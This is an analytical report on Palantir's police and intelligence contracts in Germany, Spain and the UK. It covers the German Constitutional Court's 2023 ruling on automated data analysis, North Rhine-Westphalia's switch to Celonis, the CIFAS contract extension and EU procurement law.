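Hesse bought Gotham in 2017 and runs it under the name hessenDATA. *Automated data analysis* (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2023), the English version of a judgment by Germany's Constitutional Court, describes the system in unusual detail. hessenDATA copied data at regular intervals from three police databases and took in phone records, the contents of seized mobile phones and messages between police stations. In December 2022, when the court held its hearing, 2,099 people had access to the platform. The police used it in about 14,000 cases a year.

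North Rhine-Westphalia's criminal police office began looking for a supplier in mid-2019 and expected to pay €14 million. Every bid came in above €20 million. Palantir won, with five years of licences costing €22 million before tax. Work by other companies added €13 million, and the whole project had cost €39 million by September 2022, according to *NRW-Polizei* (Hell and Kartheuser, 2022), a report for the broadcaster WDR. The police call the system DAR. It can draw on police databases, the weapons register, the residents' register and driving licence records. Some accounts say officers have used it since 2019, but they probably started later because the project ran far behind schedule.

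Bavaria calls its version VeRA. Baden-Württemberg joined last, and its police were due to start using the software in the second quarter of 2026, according to Dr. Web's *Palantir in fünf Bundesländern* (2026).

| State | System | Bought | Palantir contract ends | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesse | hessenDATA | 2017 | 2027 | Looking for a replacement |
| North Rhine-Westphalia | DAR | After a tender in 2019 | October 2027 | Celonis |
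| Bavaria | VeRA | Framework contract of 2022 | 2027 or later | Expects to change supplier |
| Baden-Württemberg | Palantir's Gotham and part of Foundry | March 2025 | 2030 | Looking for a replacement |

### The Constitutional Court's ruling of February 2023

On 16 February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the police laws of Hesse and Hamburg. Hamburg had largely copied Hesse's clause on data analysis but had never used it. Both laws let the police run an analysis either to avert a danger to certain important interests or, as a precaution, to prevent serious crimes that might happen later.

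The court struck down the precautionary purpose, which covered about 12,000 of Hesse's 14,000 cases a year. It left the power to avert dangers in place without examining it, because it found the complaints about that power inadmissible.

The court did not object in principle to software that joins police databases, and it accepted that such software can reveal signs of a planned attack that officers would otherwise miss. But it was concerned that the analysis produces new knowledge about people, which can be more intrusive than the original collection of the data. The court judges such laws by which data the police may use, what they may do with them, and how concrete a danger must be before they start the analysis.

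The intrusion grows with the amount and sensitivity of the data. A legislature can reduce it by excluding biometric or social media data, for instance, or by limiting the analysis to suspects and their close contacts. The latter limit would protect Anna Berger, the burglary witness in the invented example, whose number is in a police database only because she tried to help.

The method of analysis matters just as much. An officer who looks up one known phone number in three databases is making a simple comparison. Letting software search everybody's records for statistical oddities, without starting from a fact in a case, is far more intrusive because the search itself creates the suspicion. The court considers it particularly serious if the software also rates how dangerous a person is. Self-learning systems need special safeguards because even their users may not understand how they reach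 a result.

How high the threshold must be then depends on the permitted data and methods. The Bundesverfassungsgericht's press release *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023) sets out the levels.

| What the law allows | When the police may use it |
|---|---|
| Serious intrusion, such as profiles of people drawn from large amounts of data | Facts point to an identifiable danger to life, liberty or something of similar weight |
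| Less serious intrusion | An identifiable danger of a fairly serious crime; an earlier start is possible if especially important interests are at stake |
| Only findings that officers could realistically make by hand, more slowly | The ordinary rules on reusing police data may be enough |

The laws in Hesse and Hamburg limited neither the data nor the methods, so they needed the highest threshold, and they fell far short of it. Hesse explained that its officers used the precautionary power only after a crime or suspected crime, when they expected similar crimes to follow. Neither this practice nor the fact that software for unlimited analysis did not yet exist changed the outcome, because the court judges what a law permits, not what the police currently do with it.

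A law that sets no limits is therefore unconstitutional whether the police use Gotham, ArgonOS or a program they wrote themselves. The judges mention the software's origin in only one passage, where they warn that third parties could secretly manipulate or access data if the software comes from private companies or foreign states. Switching to a German company does not remove this concern, because it is also a private company.

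Hamburg's clause became void at once. Hesse could keep using its own until 30 September 2023, but only when the police suspected a particularly serious crime, expected similar ones that would endanger lives or the security of the state, and gave written reasons in each case. They also had to leave out material from phone tapping, bugged homes and undercover investigators.

### Complaints since the ruling

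Hesse amended its law in June 2023. Tobias Singelnstein, a law professor who had represented complainants in the first case, then challenged the new version in *Verfassungsbeschwerdeschrift HSOG*, a complaint by the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF). The GFF also challenged Bavaria's rules in 2025. Both complaints were still pending in 2026.

A complaint against North Rhine-Westphalia's law was already before the court in February 2023, but the judges did not join it to the other two. The state's interior ministry said at the time that it hoped for a decision by the end of September. The state's data protection commissioner, Bettina Gayk, still doubted in her report for 2025 that the law was constitutional, which suggests that no ruling had settled the question by then. Police forces can therefore use such a platform for years without knowing whether its legal basis is sound.

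In *Die Analyse vergisst nichts* (2026), the legal scholars Bergemann and Kinz find it hard to understand why legislators make so little use of the limits the court suggested, especially limits on which databases can be used.

Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, goes further and objects to the police merging data on suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders into a permanent pool before anyone runs a search. The laws set neither time limits for this pool nor conditions for adding someone to it, which Botta considers enough to make them unconstitutional. Hesse's interior minister had told the court that regular copying from the source databases ensures that the platform meets their deletion deadlines. That addresses outdated records but not who should be in the pool. If the court adopted Botta's view, the states would have to change how their platforms work, whoever supplies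 them.

According to Pfeffer's *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* (2026), these tools also usually count as high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, which imposes duties such as human oversight on such systems.

### How North Rhine-Westphalia chose Celonis

The police put the contract for DAR's successor out to tender across Europe in April 2026. More than a dozen consortia bid, according to *Palantir Aktie*, an article on an investor website that cites CORRECTIV. The finalists were Celonis, from Munich, and two French companies, ChapsVision and the IT services firm Sopra Steria. Dagens PS's *Tyska Celonis satsar en miljard för att utmana omstridda Palantir*, a Swedish summary of reporting by Handelsblatt, adds that the state invited Palantir to bid but that Palantir declined.

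ChapsVision lost even though both the French and the German domestic intelligence services had chosen its software that year. The police have not published their evaluation, so it is unclear whether the reason was quality, price or something specific to police work.

The interior ministry announced the result on 24 November. The contract runs for at most seven years, and the ministry said Celonis met the police's technical and security requirements, according to Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Umstrittene Polizeisoftware*. The software will run on the police's own secure infrastructure.

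Palantir's contract lasts until October 2027, which leaves about eleven months for the switch. ChapsVision expects to need longer than that at France's DGSI. About 1,700 officers recently had access to DAR and will have to learn the new software. The state also fell far behind schedule when it introduced Palantir's software.

The state has already extended Palantir's contract to October 2026 and signed a bridging contract for another year. If Celonis is late, the state will need a further extension from Palantir. Before the award, Julia Höller, a deputy leader of the Greens in the state parliament, warned that the temporary solution could turn into an endless series of extensions.

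### The price

The ministry said it was paying less than it had paid Palantir but gave no amount. One of Handelsblatt's sources put the contract at €15 million. If that covers all seven years, it comes to a little over €2 million a year, about half the €4.4 million a year that Palantir's first licences cost.

The comparison is unreliable because the services included in the €15 million are not public. The final cost could also exceed that figure, as it did with DAR. In 2019 the state expected to pay €14 million for DAR, but three years later it had spent nearly three times as much, a third of it on other companies. The extra costs came from work around the software, and much of that work will be needed again with a new supplier.

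### Herbert Reul's change of position

Herbert Reul, the state's Christian Democratic interior minister, defended Palantir for years. In 2022 he told WDR that the software was quite banal, not a magic weapon. After the court's ruling in February 2023, his ministry called the software indispensable for recognising imminent crimes quickly, according to ExtremNews' *NRW-Innenministerium hält Palantir-Software für "unverzichtbar"*.

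By 2026 he was saying that everyone would prefer a European alternative, partly because of the unpredictability of US politics under Donald Trump. But his view of the tool itself has not changed. taz's *Abkehr von Palantir* reports that on the day of the award he said he had always made clear that he would not take this technology away from investigators.

The Greens, who govern with Reul's party, welcomed the change, as did the opposition Social Democrats and Free Democrats. Mona Neubaur, the Green deputy premier, said the police's ability to work must not depend on political decisions in Washington. Marcel Hafke of the Free Democrats claimed the decision as a success for his party. He added that sovereignty depends on the state's actual control over data and technology, not only on where a supplier is registered, according to UA.News' *North Rhine-Westphalia police to replace Palantir with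 Celonis*.

### What Celonis made before

Celonis was founded in 2011 and has about 3,500 employees. Its main business is process mining, which reconstructs how work actually moves through an organisation. When a company buys a machine part, for example, its computers record the time of each step, such as the order, approval, delivery and invoice, usually with an order number. Celonis's software collects these records, puts them in sequence and shows where orders get stuck.

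Celonis's customers include BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Deutsche Telekom, and the company says that three quarters of the companies in Germany's DAX share index use its platform. Its public customers include the Dutch migration administration and the health system of an Australian state. The US state of Oklahoma used the software to examine purchasing data from 118 agencies.

This experience is useful for connecting large, messy databases. Felix Freiling, a computer science professor at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, told Handelsblatt that combining data from different sources is the biggest problem in changing systems, and that large suppliers have an advantage there. But police data pose a difficulty that is less common in purchasing, because a witness statement, a traffic accident and a call record have no shared identifier like the order number that ties a delivery to its invoice.

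Celonis admits it has to learn. Leander Hartenauer, who runs its German defence and security business, said the police think in situations rather than processes. In a hostage-taking, for example, they need to know what information is available at a particular place and moment.

### What is known of the police product

Celonis developed the product under the project name Metropolis and presented it in Berlin in late October 2026, about a month before the award. Its official name is "Celonis for investigative and security authorities", but the news agency dpa calls it Lens. North Rhine-Westphalia placed the first German order for it, according to Reuters' *Kein Palantir* (2026).

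The best description of the software so far is Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Polizeisoftware in NRW*, written after the Berlin presentation. The software links people, places, events and documents in a shared model, much as Gotham does. It also puts events in chronological order, so an officer can see whether a phone call came before or after an arrest. Officers can add their own links and findings and save them for colleagues with the right permissions.

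Some functions come directly from Celonis's older business. In a money laundering case, the software can show payments as a sequence from one account to the next, instead of as rows in a spreadsheet. It is also supposed to read reports of suspected crimes that arrive as PDF files and assign them to the right people and cases. Staff now often copy details from these reports by hand. Nobody has yet measured how much time this would save the police in North Rhine-Westphalia.

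Celonis promises that the police can run the platform with their own staff, choose their own AI models and extend the system through open interfaces. Baden-Württemberg's police, by contrast, depend on Palantir's help. Whether Celonis's promise holds depends partly on whether the police can hire and keep people with the necessary skills.

For the AI functions, Celonis (2026) announced a partnership in June with deepset, a German company that makes an open-source framework for AI applications. The announcement names policing as one of the intended uses.

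Celonis plans to invest more than €100 million in this business by 2029. It had only about 60 employees in the field before the award, though it has reportedly hired Palantir's former head for Germany. Celonis gives both Munich and New York as its headquarters, so it is less entirely German than the politicians' statements suggest. Like ChapsVision, it could therefore receive US orders for customer data.

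### Palantir's response

Palantir sent a statement to the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger, whose article *Polizeisoftware in NRW* describes it as confrontational. The company warned, without giving evidence, that the lives and freedom of German citizens could come to depend on unproven applications that are not competitive outside Germany. "Unproven" is fair, since no police force is known to have used the Celonis product in daily work. The claim about competitiveness is weaker, because Celonis sells its main platform in many countries and its police product is only weeks old.

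Palantir also asked for proof that the state had considered all available products and compared their performance. But it had declined to enter the tender, where the police could have compared its software with competing products. Palantir said it had not bid for any contract with a German security authority since 2022, partly because, in its view, politicians confuse digital sovereignty with a supplier's German origin. Baden-Württemberg bought Palantir's software in 2025, but it did so by joining Bavaria's framework contract, so Palantir's statement can still be true.

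Palantir may have stayed out for financial reasons as well as on principle. Bidding in a long tender for a contract worth perhaps €15 million was not an attractive use of its staff. Karp had told Handelsblatt some weeks earlier that "every penny" he spends in Germany slows the growth of the whole business. In the second quarter of 2026, Palantir's US revenue rose by 115%, while revenue elsewhere grew by about a third.

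### Wider powers for the new software

North Rhine-Westphalia is changing its police law as well as its supplier. The old law banned data mining, in which software searches for patterns on its own. In February 2023 the ministry cited this ban as the main difference between its law and the laws the court had just struck down. A statement submitted to the Landtag NRW, the state parliament, had already pointed out that the police could still automate much of their analysis under the ban.

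An amendment now lifts the ban on artificial intelligence and makes data mining possible. The police may therefore be able to do more with Celonis than they could with Palantir. DAR was meant to let officers look up specific information, such as which cases mention a particular car. With data mining, the software could itself suggest people to look at more closely, including witnesses and victims who happen to fit a pattern.

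The Constitutional Court set its strictest conditions for this kind of method. The state can no longer argue that its law excludes such methods, so it has to rely on limits to the data and a high threshold of danger. Gayk says the legislature did not take up her objections, although she raised them several times.

### The states that still use Palantir

Bavaria, Hesse and Baden-Württemberg continue to use Palantir's software. Hesse is under the most time pressure because its contract ends in 2027, the same year as North Rhine-Westphalia's. Its police have used Gotham longer than any other German force, so they probably have the most links, habits and training to replace. If Hesse waits to see how Celonis performs in North Rhine-Westphalia, it will almost certainly need a contract extension.

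Baden-Württemberg's government wants to stop using Palantir's software, but its police only began to introduce it in 2026 and the contract lasts until 2030. Officers will spend the next few years learning a system that the state plans to give up. The delay does let the state choose a successor after Celonis has been in service for two or three years.

Other states are entering the market for data analysis software. Schleswig-Holstein planned to open a tender in May 2026 and did not disclose its criteria in advance. Saxony-Anhalt passed a new police law in February despite harsh criticism from experts. Neither the tender nor the law commits its state to Palantir.

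### The dispute over federal police

Federal Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt, of Bavaria's conservative CSU, wants the BKA and the Federal Police to have similar tools. On 29 April 2026 the cabinet adopted bills that would let them analyse their data with AI, compare photos of suspects with pictures on the internet, and use police data to test and train software. Dobrindt said the aim was to keep up with criminals and growing amounts of data, not to create new databases about citizens, according to taz's *Mehr Ermittlungsbefugnisse für Polizei*.

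The justice ministry, which the Social Democrats run, contributed a bill on criminal procedure. The bill would also affect state police, because federal law governs how they investigate past crimes, while state law governs how they prevent crimes. It would give investigators a legal basis for using platforms such as Gotham. *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall* (Brüning, 2026) criticises the bill for setting low thresholds and not requiring a judge's approval.

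The Social Democrats support the new powers but reject Palantir. Justice Minister Stefanie Hubig has said that federal authorities will certainly not get the software. *Software Palantir*, an opinion piece in taz, reports that the interior ministry nevertheless kept examining various products, expressly including Palantir's. It argues that Hubig has kept her promise politically but broken it in substance, because the bill creates the conditions for such a system and a later government could choose a different supplier.

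Among the opposition parties, the Greens would accept automated analysis if the state developed the software itself, or at least excluded untrustworthy non-European manufacturers such as Palantir, while The Left has called for a ban on automated facial recognition. junge Welt's *Dobrindt will die Daten* reports that about 167,000 people had signed a petition against Palantir by July. Rohrbach (2026) finds in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* that, whichever supplier is chosen, the bills leave open how to prevent discrimination, what human control should involve and how affected people can defend themselves in court.

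The Bundestag had scheduled the first reading for 8 July, just before its summer break, and the bills were still drafts in early September. In late November, a purchase for the federal police was still being planned. If Celonis bids, it can now cite its contract with Germany's most populous state, but the federal government may have to choose before police have used the software for a full year.

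## Spain: an instruction to avoid Palantir and a contract renewed

CIFAS, the intelligence centre of the Spanish armed forces, uses Palantir's Gotham under Spain's only known contract with the company. In the summer of 2026, Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez's office reportedly told state-owned companies to avoid Palantir, and in October newspapers reported that the government would let the CIFAS contract lapse. CIFAS reportedly extended the contract for three years on 30 November, the day it expired. Official documents cover the original purchase well, but the accounts of the instruction and the extension rest on unnamed sources, most of whom spoke to one newspaper, El Confidencial.

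### How CIFAS bought Gotham

CIFAS supplies the defence minister and the military leadership with intelligence on crises abroad that could affect Spain. Its use of Gotham began with a small trial, which the defence ministry awarded to Palantir's Spanish subsidiary on 18 November 2022. The subsidiary was the only bidder, according to the notice in the state gazette, BOE (2022).

Ministerio de Defensa's *CONTRATO EMAD PALANTIR TECHNOLOGIES* (2023) describes the four-month trial, in which military analysts, ministry technicians and Palantir engineers examined whether Gotham suited military intelligence. They checked whether it could bring data of different origins and formats into a model made for CIFAS. They also looked at search, link diagrams, timelines and maps, and at the logs kept on every user, including administrators. Finally, they assessed open interfaces and export in open formats,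 which affect how hard it is to leave a supplier later. The ministry considered the trial a success but did not publish the results.

The ministry awarded the trial without a public tender, citing "technical exclusivity", meaning that only one supplier could do the job. The phrase comes from a freedom of information request in which the applicant repeated what the ministry had told her. She asked which other firms it had consulted and what Palantir could do that they could not. The ministry replied that Gotham had already passed an internal selection process, and withheld the rest as classified or commercially sensitive.

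She complained to Spain's transparency council, the Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno, which rejected her complaint in February 2024. In its *Resolución reclamación art. 24 LTAIBG* (2024), the council doubted that the secrecy rules cover everything about a contractor's exclusive technical abilities, but concluded that publishing the details would harm both national defence and Palantir's business. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether Palantir was the only option.

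The main contract followed in 2023, again without a public tender. The cabinet authorised it on 5 September, when Sánchez was leading a caretaker government after that summer's election. It covers software licences, maintenance and a team of specialists to install the system, and was to run until 30 November 2026, according to Europa Press' *El Gobierno aprueba 16,5 millones para el Sistema de Inteligencia* (2023). The ministry awarded it on 10 October for €16.54 million. BOE's *Anuncio de formalización de contratos* (2023) lists price as the only criterion, which made little difference because Palantir had again made the only offer.

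Press reports give several prices for this contract. *Defensa adjudica a Palantir, contratista de la CIA, el análisis de inteligencia*, in El Confidencial Digital, gives €20 million, which is the original sum with value added tax. The value before tax later rose by 18%, to €19.48 million, according to a defence staff document that the digital rights association APFE obtained and the Catalan news site El Món has seen. El Món does not explain what the extra €3 million paid for. It also reports that the 2022 trial cost €256,200.

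### Questions in parliament

By the spring of 2026 the contract had half a year left, and left-wing parties began asking what would happen next. In May the defence minister, Margarita Robles, avoided the question, saying only that ethics in artificial intelligence was very important, "even in companies like Palantir", according to El Periódico's *El Gobierno no aclara si España ampliará su contrato militar* (2026).

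Guijarro (2026), a member of parliament for the left-wing alliance Sumar, had asked in writing whether the government planned to replace Gotham or keep using it after the contract ended. In its reply of 11 June, the government did not answer the question but said that the ministry chooses such tools only on technical, operational and security grounds (Gobierno de España, *Respuesta del Gobierno*, 2026).

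The government was more forthcoming about data. Gobierno de España's *Respuesta del Gobierno* (2026), its 10 June answer to two other Sumar members, says that the servers are on defence ministry premises, in a classified network that cannot be reached from outside. It also says that Palantir has no direct or remote access to the data and that no subcontractor is involved. The answer to Guijarro adds that Palantir has no access even during maintenance and support. According to both answers, the system is not used to profile individuals or for mass surveillance.

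These assurances go further than those from Baden-Württemberg, which allow visits by vetted Palantir staff. The Spanish contract nevertheless pays for a team of specialists. The specialists could advise ministry technicians who do the work themselves, or they could use invented test data.

### The instruction of July 2026

Citing unnamed sources, El Confidencial reported on 1 July that Moncloa, the prime minister's office, had told companies controlled by the state holding company SEPI not to sign anything new with Palantir. Bicer (2026), in an English summary for the Turkish news agency Anadolu, notes that the government announced no formal ban. The guidance reportedly mattered most to companies in communications, defence and public infrastructure.

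The instruction seems to have reached companies through their boards. Board sources at several listed companies said the government had told them to avoid "any contract with Palantir Technologies that could put national sovereignty at risk", according to La Nueva España's *Moncloa veta a la multinacional estadounidense Palantir en contratos y empresas públicas* (2026). Read literally, this rules out only some contracts, so a shipyard could still buy Palantir software to schedule its welders. But directors who hear this from a large shareholder are unlikely to risk finding out which contracts are allowed.

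El Món gives a slightly different account, in which Moncloa sent a notice to public institutions as well as companies. If so, a written text may exist, but nobody has published it.

On 7 July the digital minister, Óscar López, told reporters in Geneva that "there is no veto on any company in Spain", though he also called for more European technological autonomy, according to Europa Press (2026). His denial is compatible with El Confidencial's report if the government gave its advice in private and never issued an order.

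The instruction apparently had some effect. Andrés (2026) reports in *Defensa quiere dejar de depender de la IA militar de Palantir* that planned deals with Navantia and the Guardia Civil were halted. Navantia, the state shipbuilder, belongs to SEPI, but the Guardia Civil, a national police force, does not. Either the instruction went beyond SEPI, as El Món's version suggests, or the Guardia Civil stopped for its own reasons. SEPI and the Guardia Civil have both accepted requests from APFE for information about Palantir.

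The defence ministry, meanwhile, was reportedly negotiating with Palantir to renew and expand its contracts. On 28 July, four weeks after the instruction, the defence staff told APFE that the CIFAS contract remained in force and that no decision had been taken to withdraw from it. The staff refused to say whether they were preparing a renewal, because that information was classified.

Alejandro Pozo, a conflict researcher who has followed Palantir for more than a decade, told the Catalan newspaper Ara that the public knows only what the government has chosen to disclose and that there may be more contracts. In *Palantir y los riesgos de no ser suficientemente 'inteligente'*, Pozo Marín (2026) argued in October that using the software makes Spain more vulnerable to Donald Trump and to Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu.

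### Indra and Telefónica as replacements

On 21 October the Barcelona newspaper La Vanguardia reported that the government would not renew the CIFAS contract and would turn to Indra and Telefónica instead. Sánchez had called a general election about two weeks earlier. The state would have been buying from two companies it partly owns through SEPI.

IndraMind, the artificial intelligence and cybersecurity division of the defence and technology group Indra, was to supply the main alternative. The telecoms company Telefónica has experience with secure networks and hosting. An intelligence system needs both, but they do not by themselves find links between people and events.

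Andrés writes that neither company's product had reached Palantir's technical level, and that the chiefs of staff were pressing for a renewal. Unnamed military sources later made the same point about fusing and analysing intelligence. No public test supports or refutes these claims, and the military sources had an interest in keeping a tool that their analysts knew. Still, the doubts are plausible, because nobody has named an intelligence service that already uses an Indra or Telefónica product in place of Gotham.

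The ministry took four months to test Gotham, which is a rough guide to how long testing a replacement would take. A replacement would have to do everything on that list, from building a data model for CIFAS to logging what administrators do. When La Vanguardia published its report, the contract had 40 days left, too few for a trial of the same length, let alone for moving three years of files. France's DGSI, by comparison, is keeping Palantir until 2028 while it installs a successor.

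Without some extension, CIFAS would therefore almost certainly have had to work without such software for a while. North Rhine-Westphalia's police, in a similar position, signed a one-year bridging contract. Three years is much longer than a government needs for a bridging contract if it is serious about replacing the product.

### The extension of 30 November

Spain voted on 29 November, and Sánchez's Socialists did badly. The following day, before Sánchez resigned as party leader, CIFAS extended the Palantir contract for three years. El Confidencial broke this story too, citing what it called sources in the sector, who could be Palantir's competitors or people close to the company. Alteridad's *El servicio de inteligencia militar Cifas renueva el acuerdo con Palantir* (2026) quotes El Confidencial's report that the new contract is classified and, unlike the 2023 one, will not appear in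 the state gazette. Spain's official secrets law sets no time limit for such classification, so the contract may stay secret indefinitely.

The military's reasons are also known only from unnamed sources. *La inteligencia militar renovó el contrato con Palantir horas después del 29N* (César, 2026) reports that CIFAS put "operational effectiveness" ahead of the political instruction at a time of growing concern about hybrid attacks. Military sources pointed out that NATO and the Ukrainian army also use Palantir's software.

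Enrique Santiago, United Left's parliamentary spokesman, accused the military of "insubordination and disobedience" on 2 December. He named the army's general staff, although CIFAS belongs to the joint defence staff. He also called the software a security hole, saying that all the information in the system ends up in the United States. He offered no evidence for this claim, which contradicts the government's June answers.

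Extending the contract was insubordination only if an order to replace Palantir had reached CIFAS. Europa Press writes only that Sánchez had "supposedly" given instructions to replace Palantir with Indra, and nobody has published them. CIFAS answers to the chief of the defence staff, who answers to Defence Minister Robles. Her ministry had reportedly been negotiating a renewal since the summer, so she may well have known of the extension and approved it.

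Spanish ministries need cabinet authorisation for contracts worth €12 million or more, and the cabinet authorised the 2023 contract. If the extension costs about as much, the cabinet should have authorised it too, which would mean that CIFAS acted with the government's consent. If the cabinet did not authorise it, either the price was lower or the ministry used some exception for secret contracts. César says the commanders could face disciplinary or even criminal liability, but only if it is proved that they knowingly broke a lawful order.

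Europa Press quotes no reply from the defence ministry. The conservative leader Alberto Núñez Feijóo will probably be the next prime minister, according to OKDIARIO's *Defensa anuló antes de las elecciones parte del mega contrato* (2026). His government would inherit a contract that runs until late 2029. It could keep the contract, end it early if the terms allow, or use the remaining time to develop a Spanish product.

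The extension also makes Gotham harder to replace, because CIFAS has already had three years to build its work around the software and will now have three more.

### When a government may exclude a US supplier

Under EU law, no government has to buy from Palantir, but one that opens a tender usually cannot exclude the company just because its parent is American. The rules depend on the kind of purchase.

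| Rule | Purchases it covers | Room to keep out a US supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 2014/24/EU, the general procurement directive | Ordinary public purchases above set values, such as hospital or tax software | Little. Requirements on security and data are allowed if they fit the contract |
| WTO Agreement on Government Procurement | Purchases that each member has listed | Little for listed purchases, except those indispensable for national security or defence |
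| Directive 2009/81/EC, the defence procurement directive | Military equipment and sensitive purchases that involve classified information | Wide. It does not apply at all to contracts for intelligence activities |
| Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU | Information whose disclosure would harm essential security interests; arms and war material | Wide, but the government must show that it needs the exception |

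The general directive lists the grounds on which an authority can reject a bidder, including criminal convictions, unpaid taxes, grave professional misconduct and serious failures in earlier contracts. The list does not include a company's nationality or its founders' politics. The directive also requires equal treatment for bidders from countries that have a procurement agreement with the EU, for purchases the agreement covers. The United States is one of these countries because it and the EU both belong to the WTO procurement agreement, which opens many public contracts to each other's companies.

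Firms from countries without an agreement are in a much weaker position. The Turkish construction company Kolin lost a bid for a railway contract in Croatia and went to court because the buyer had let the winner submit documents after the deadline. In October 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-652/22 that a company from a country without a relevant agreement cannot rely on the EU's rules on equal treatment. The buyer can admit such a company, turn it away, or treat its bid less favourably.

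The Kolin judgment is of little use against Palantir, though politicians who want to buy European sometimes cite it. US companies keep their right to equal treatment where the WTO agreement covers a purchase. Palantir also bids in Europe through local subsidiaries, and under the EU treaties a company formed under Spanish law and based in Spain counts as Spanish, whoever owns it. The 2023 notice in the state gazette lists Palantir Technologies Spain as a small or medium-sized business.

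The court also held that access for bidders from outside the EU is a matter of trade policy, on which only the EU can legislate. A member state therefore cannot pass a general law that closes its tenders to companies from a particular foreign country. Where the EU has not acted, each public buyer decides whether to admit these companies to its own tender.

A public buyer can still write requirements that Palantir may find hard to meet. It could demand access to the source code, software that runs without the supplier's help, or a guarantee that no foreign authority can obtain the data. The requirements must relate to the contract, be proportionate and apply equally to every bidder.

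In Germany, two hospital companies were buying software for discharging patients, and a review body excluded a bidder because it used the European subsidiary of a US cloud provider. The higher regional court in Karlsruhe overturned that decision in September 2022, holding that a buyer may rely on a bidder's promise to process the data only in Germany unless there are concrete reasons to doubt it. Buyers who want stronger protection should therefore state it in the tender documents, where every bidder can see it, rather than assume that a US parent company disqualifies a bidder. North Rhine-Westphalia did not face this question, because it reportedly invited Palantir to bid and Palantir declined.

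Defence buyers have more freedom. Gobierno de España's *Respuesta del Gobierno* (2026), a reply to members of the far-right party Vox, states that defence contracts have their own legal framework. Under the defence directive, a buyer can require security clearances and guaranteed supply in a crisis, and can reject a company as a security risk on the basis of secret evidence. The directive's preamble also lets member states decide whether companies from outside the EU can take part.

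Article 346 allows a government to set the procurement rules aside altogether, but the Court of Justice interprets it narrowly. Austria had for years ordered its passports from a single printing company without a tender, arguing that secrecy required this. In 2018 the court ruled against Austria, which had not shown why a tender with strict confidentiality terms would not have been enough. Measures taken under the article's provision on arms must also not distort competition in products that are not specifically military, and analysis software that police forces and companies also buy is hard to describe as a weapon.

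In 2024 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised to revise the EU's procurement directives so that buyers could prefer European products in certain strategic sectors. The Commission scheduled a proposal for 2026. The European Parliament and the member states then have to agree on a text, which usually takes more than a year, so the 2014 directives still governed ordinary tenders in December 2026. The EU already has such a preference for some defence spending. Its SAFE programme, which offers up to €150 billion in loans, generally limits components from outside the EU and a few partner countries to 35% of the cost.

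### How the law applies to Spain

The procurement directives do not bind listed companies such as Indra and Telefónica when they buy software as ordinary commercial businesses. SEPI can tell the directors it appoints what the government would prefer, although directors must act in the interest of the company and all its shareholders. Asking a board to avoid Palantir is therefore probably lawful. Navantia's position is less clear because the state owns it outright. The directives would bind it if the state had founded it to meet public needs that are not commercial or industrial, but Navantia competes for shipbuilding orders, so it has a good argument that the state did not.

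The Guardia Civil is a public authority, but the deals were apparently still at the planning stage. A public body can drop a purchase before the tender starts, and no company has a right to be invited to bid. If the Guardia Civil had opened a tender and then rejected Palantir's bid because of an unwritten instruction from Moncloa, Palantir could have asked for the reasons and challenged the decision at the public contracts tribunal. The instruction would have been a poor defence, since an authority has to justify a rejection by criteria that the bidders knew beforehand.

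The law did not prevent CIFAS from leaving Palantir. The contract had an end date, and the government could have let it expire without giving a reason. It could then have bought a replacement under the defence directive or, since CIFAS is an intelligence service, possibly outside it.

It is less certain that the ministry could lawfully renew the contract without competition. EU rules require a contract's estimated value to include any optional extensions. The cabinet's 2023 estimate was the same as the price Palantir then received, so the contract probably contained no option for three more years. In that case, the agreement CIFAS signed in November would be a new contract and would need its own legal basis.

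The obvious justification is technical exclusivity, since CIFAS can argue that only Palantir can maintain Palantir's software. The Court of Justice considered a similar argument in January 2025. The Czech tax administration had used an IBM system since the 1990s and gave IBM the maintenance contract without a tender. The court ruled that a public buyer cannot use a supplier's exclusive rights to justify skipping a tender if the buyer is responsible for its dependence on that supplier. A ministry that chose Gotham without a tender in 2022 and again in 2023 would have trouble showing that it was not responsible for its dependence on Palantir.

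CIFAS may never have to show it. The defence directive exempts contracts for intelligence activities, and the ministry can argue that this contract always qualified. In 2023 the ministry still announced the planned award in the EU's official journal. The notice gave competitors a chance to object before the ministry signed, and named the tribunal where they could appeal. The ministry published no such notice in 2026. Indra or any other competitor would now have to challenge the contract without being allowed to read it.

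## The United Kingdom: the health service, the London police and the defence ministry

The United Kingdom is by far Palantir's largest customer in Europe, with contracts worth nearly £1 billion. It still has to pay about £372 million of that, according to *One end date is not an exit*, a newsletter by europeanpowell that lists 34 contracts, extensions and trials. Britain now follows its own Procurement Act rather than the EU procurement directives that bind Spain. Two of the largest contracts, for the health service and the armed forces, end in March 2029.

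### How Palantir entered the health service

Palantir's work for the NHS began in 2020 with a £1 contract to run the Covid-19 Datastore, a collection of health data for managing the pandemic. Dark (2026), in *Palantir’s UK Troubles Expose the Limits of 'Free' Tech Deals*, describes this as a tactic of charging little or nothing at first and far more later. Dark directs Foxglove, which campaigns to remove Palantir from the NHS, but in 2023 Gareth Rhys Williams, the government's chief commercial officer, made a similar criticism. He said that offering free or almost free services to gain a commercial foothold went against the principles of public procurement.

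NHS England, which runs the health service in England, paid £11.5 million to extend an earlier Palantir contract when its purchase of a permanent platform ran late, according to HSJ's *NHSE pays £11.5m to extend Palantir data contract*. In November 2023 it awarded the permanent contract to a Palantir-led consortium that includes the consultancies Accenture and PwC. NHS England's *Procurement* values the contract at £330 million over seven years. NHS England says several assessors chose the winner after an open tender. By the time of the award, Palantir had about three years of experience with NHS data, which its competitors could not easily match.

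### What the Federated Data Platform does

The platform runs on Foundry. If a patient cancels a knee operation, the hospital has to fill the gap with somebody on the waiting list who has had the right tests and needs the same kind of surgeon. It may keep this information in three separate systems. The platform combines the data, and a scheduling tool can then help staff find a suitable patient. Other tools help them plan discharges or follow patients with suspected cancer.

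The platform is "federated" because each hospital trust or regional care board runs its own copy and decides who can use it, while NHS England runs a national one. Hospitals keep their existing patient record systems as the main clinical record, so a failure of the platform would disrupt planning but would not erase patients' medical histories.

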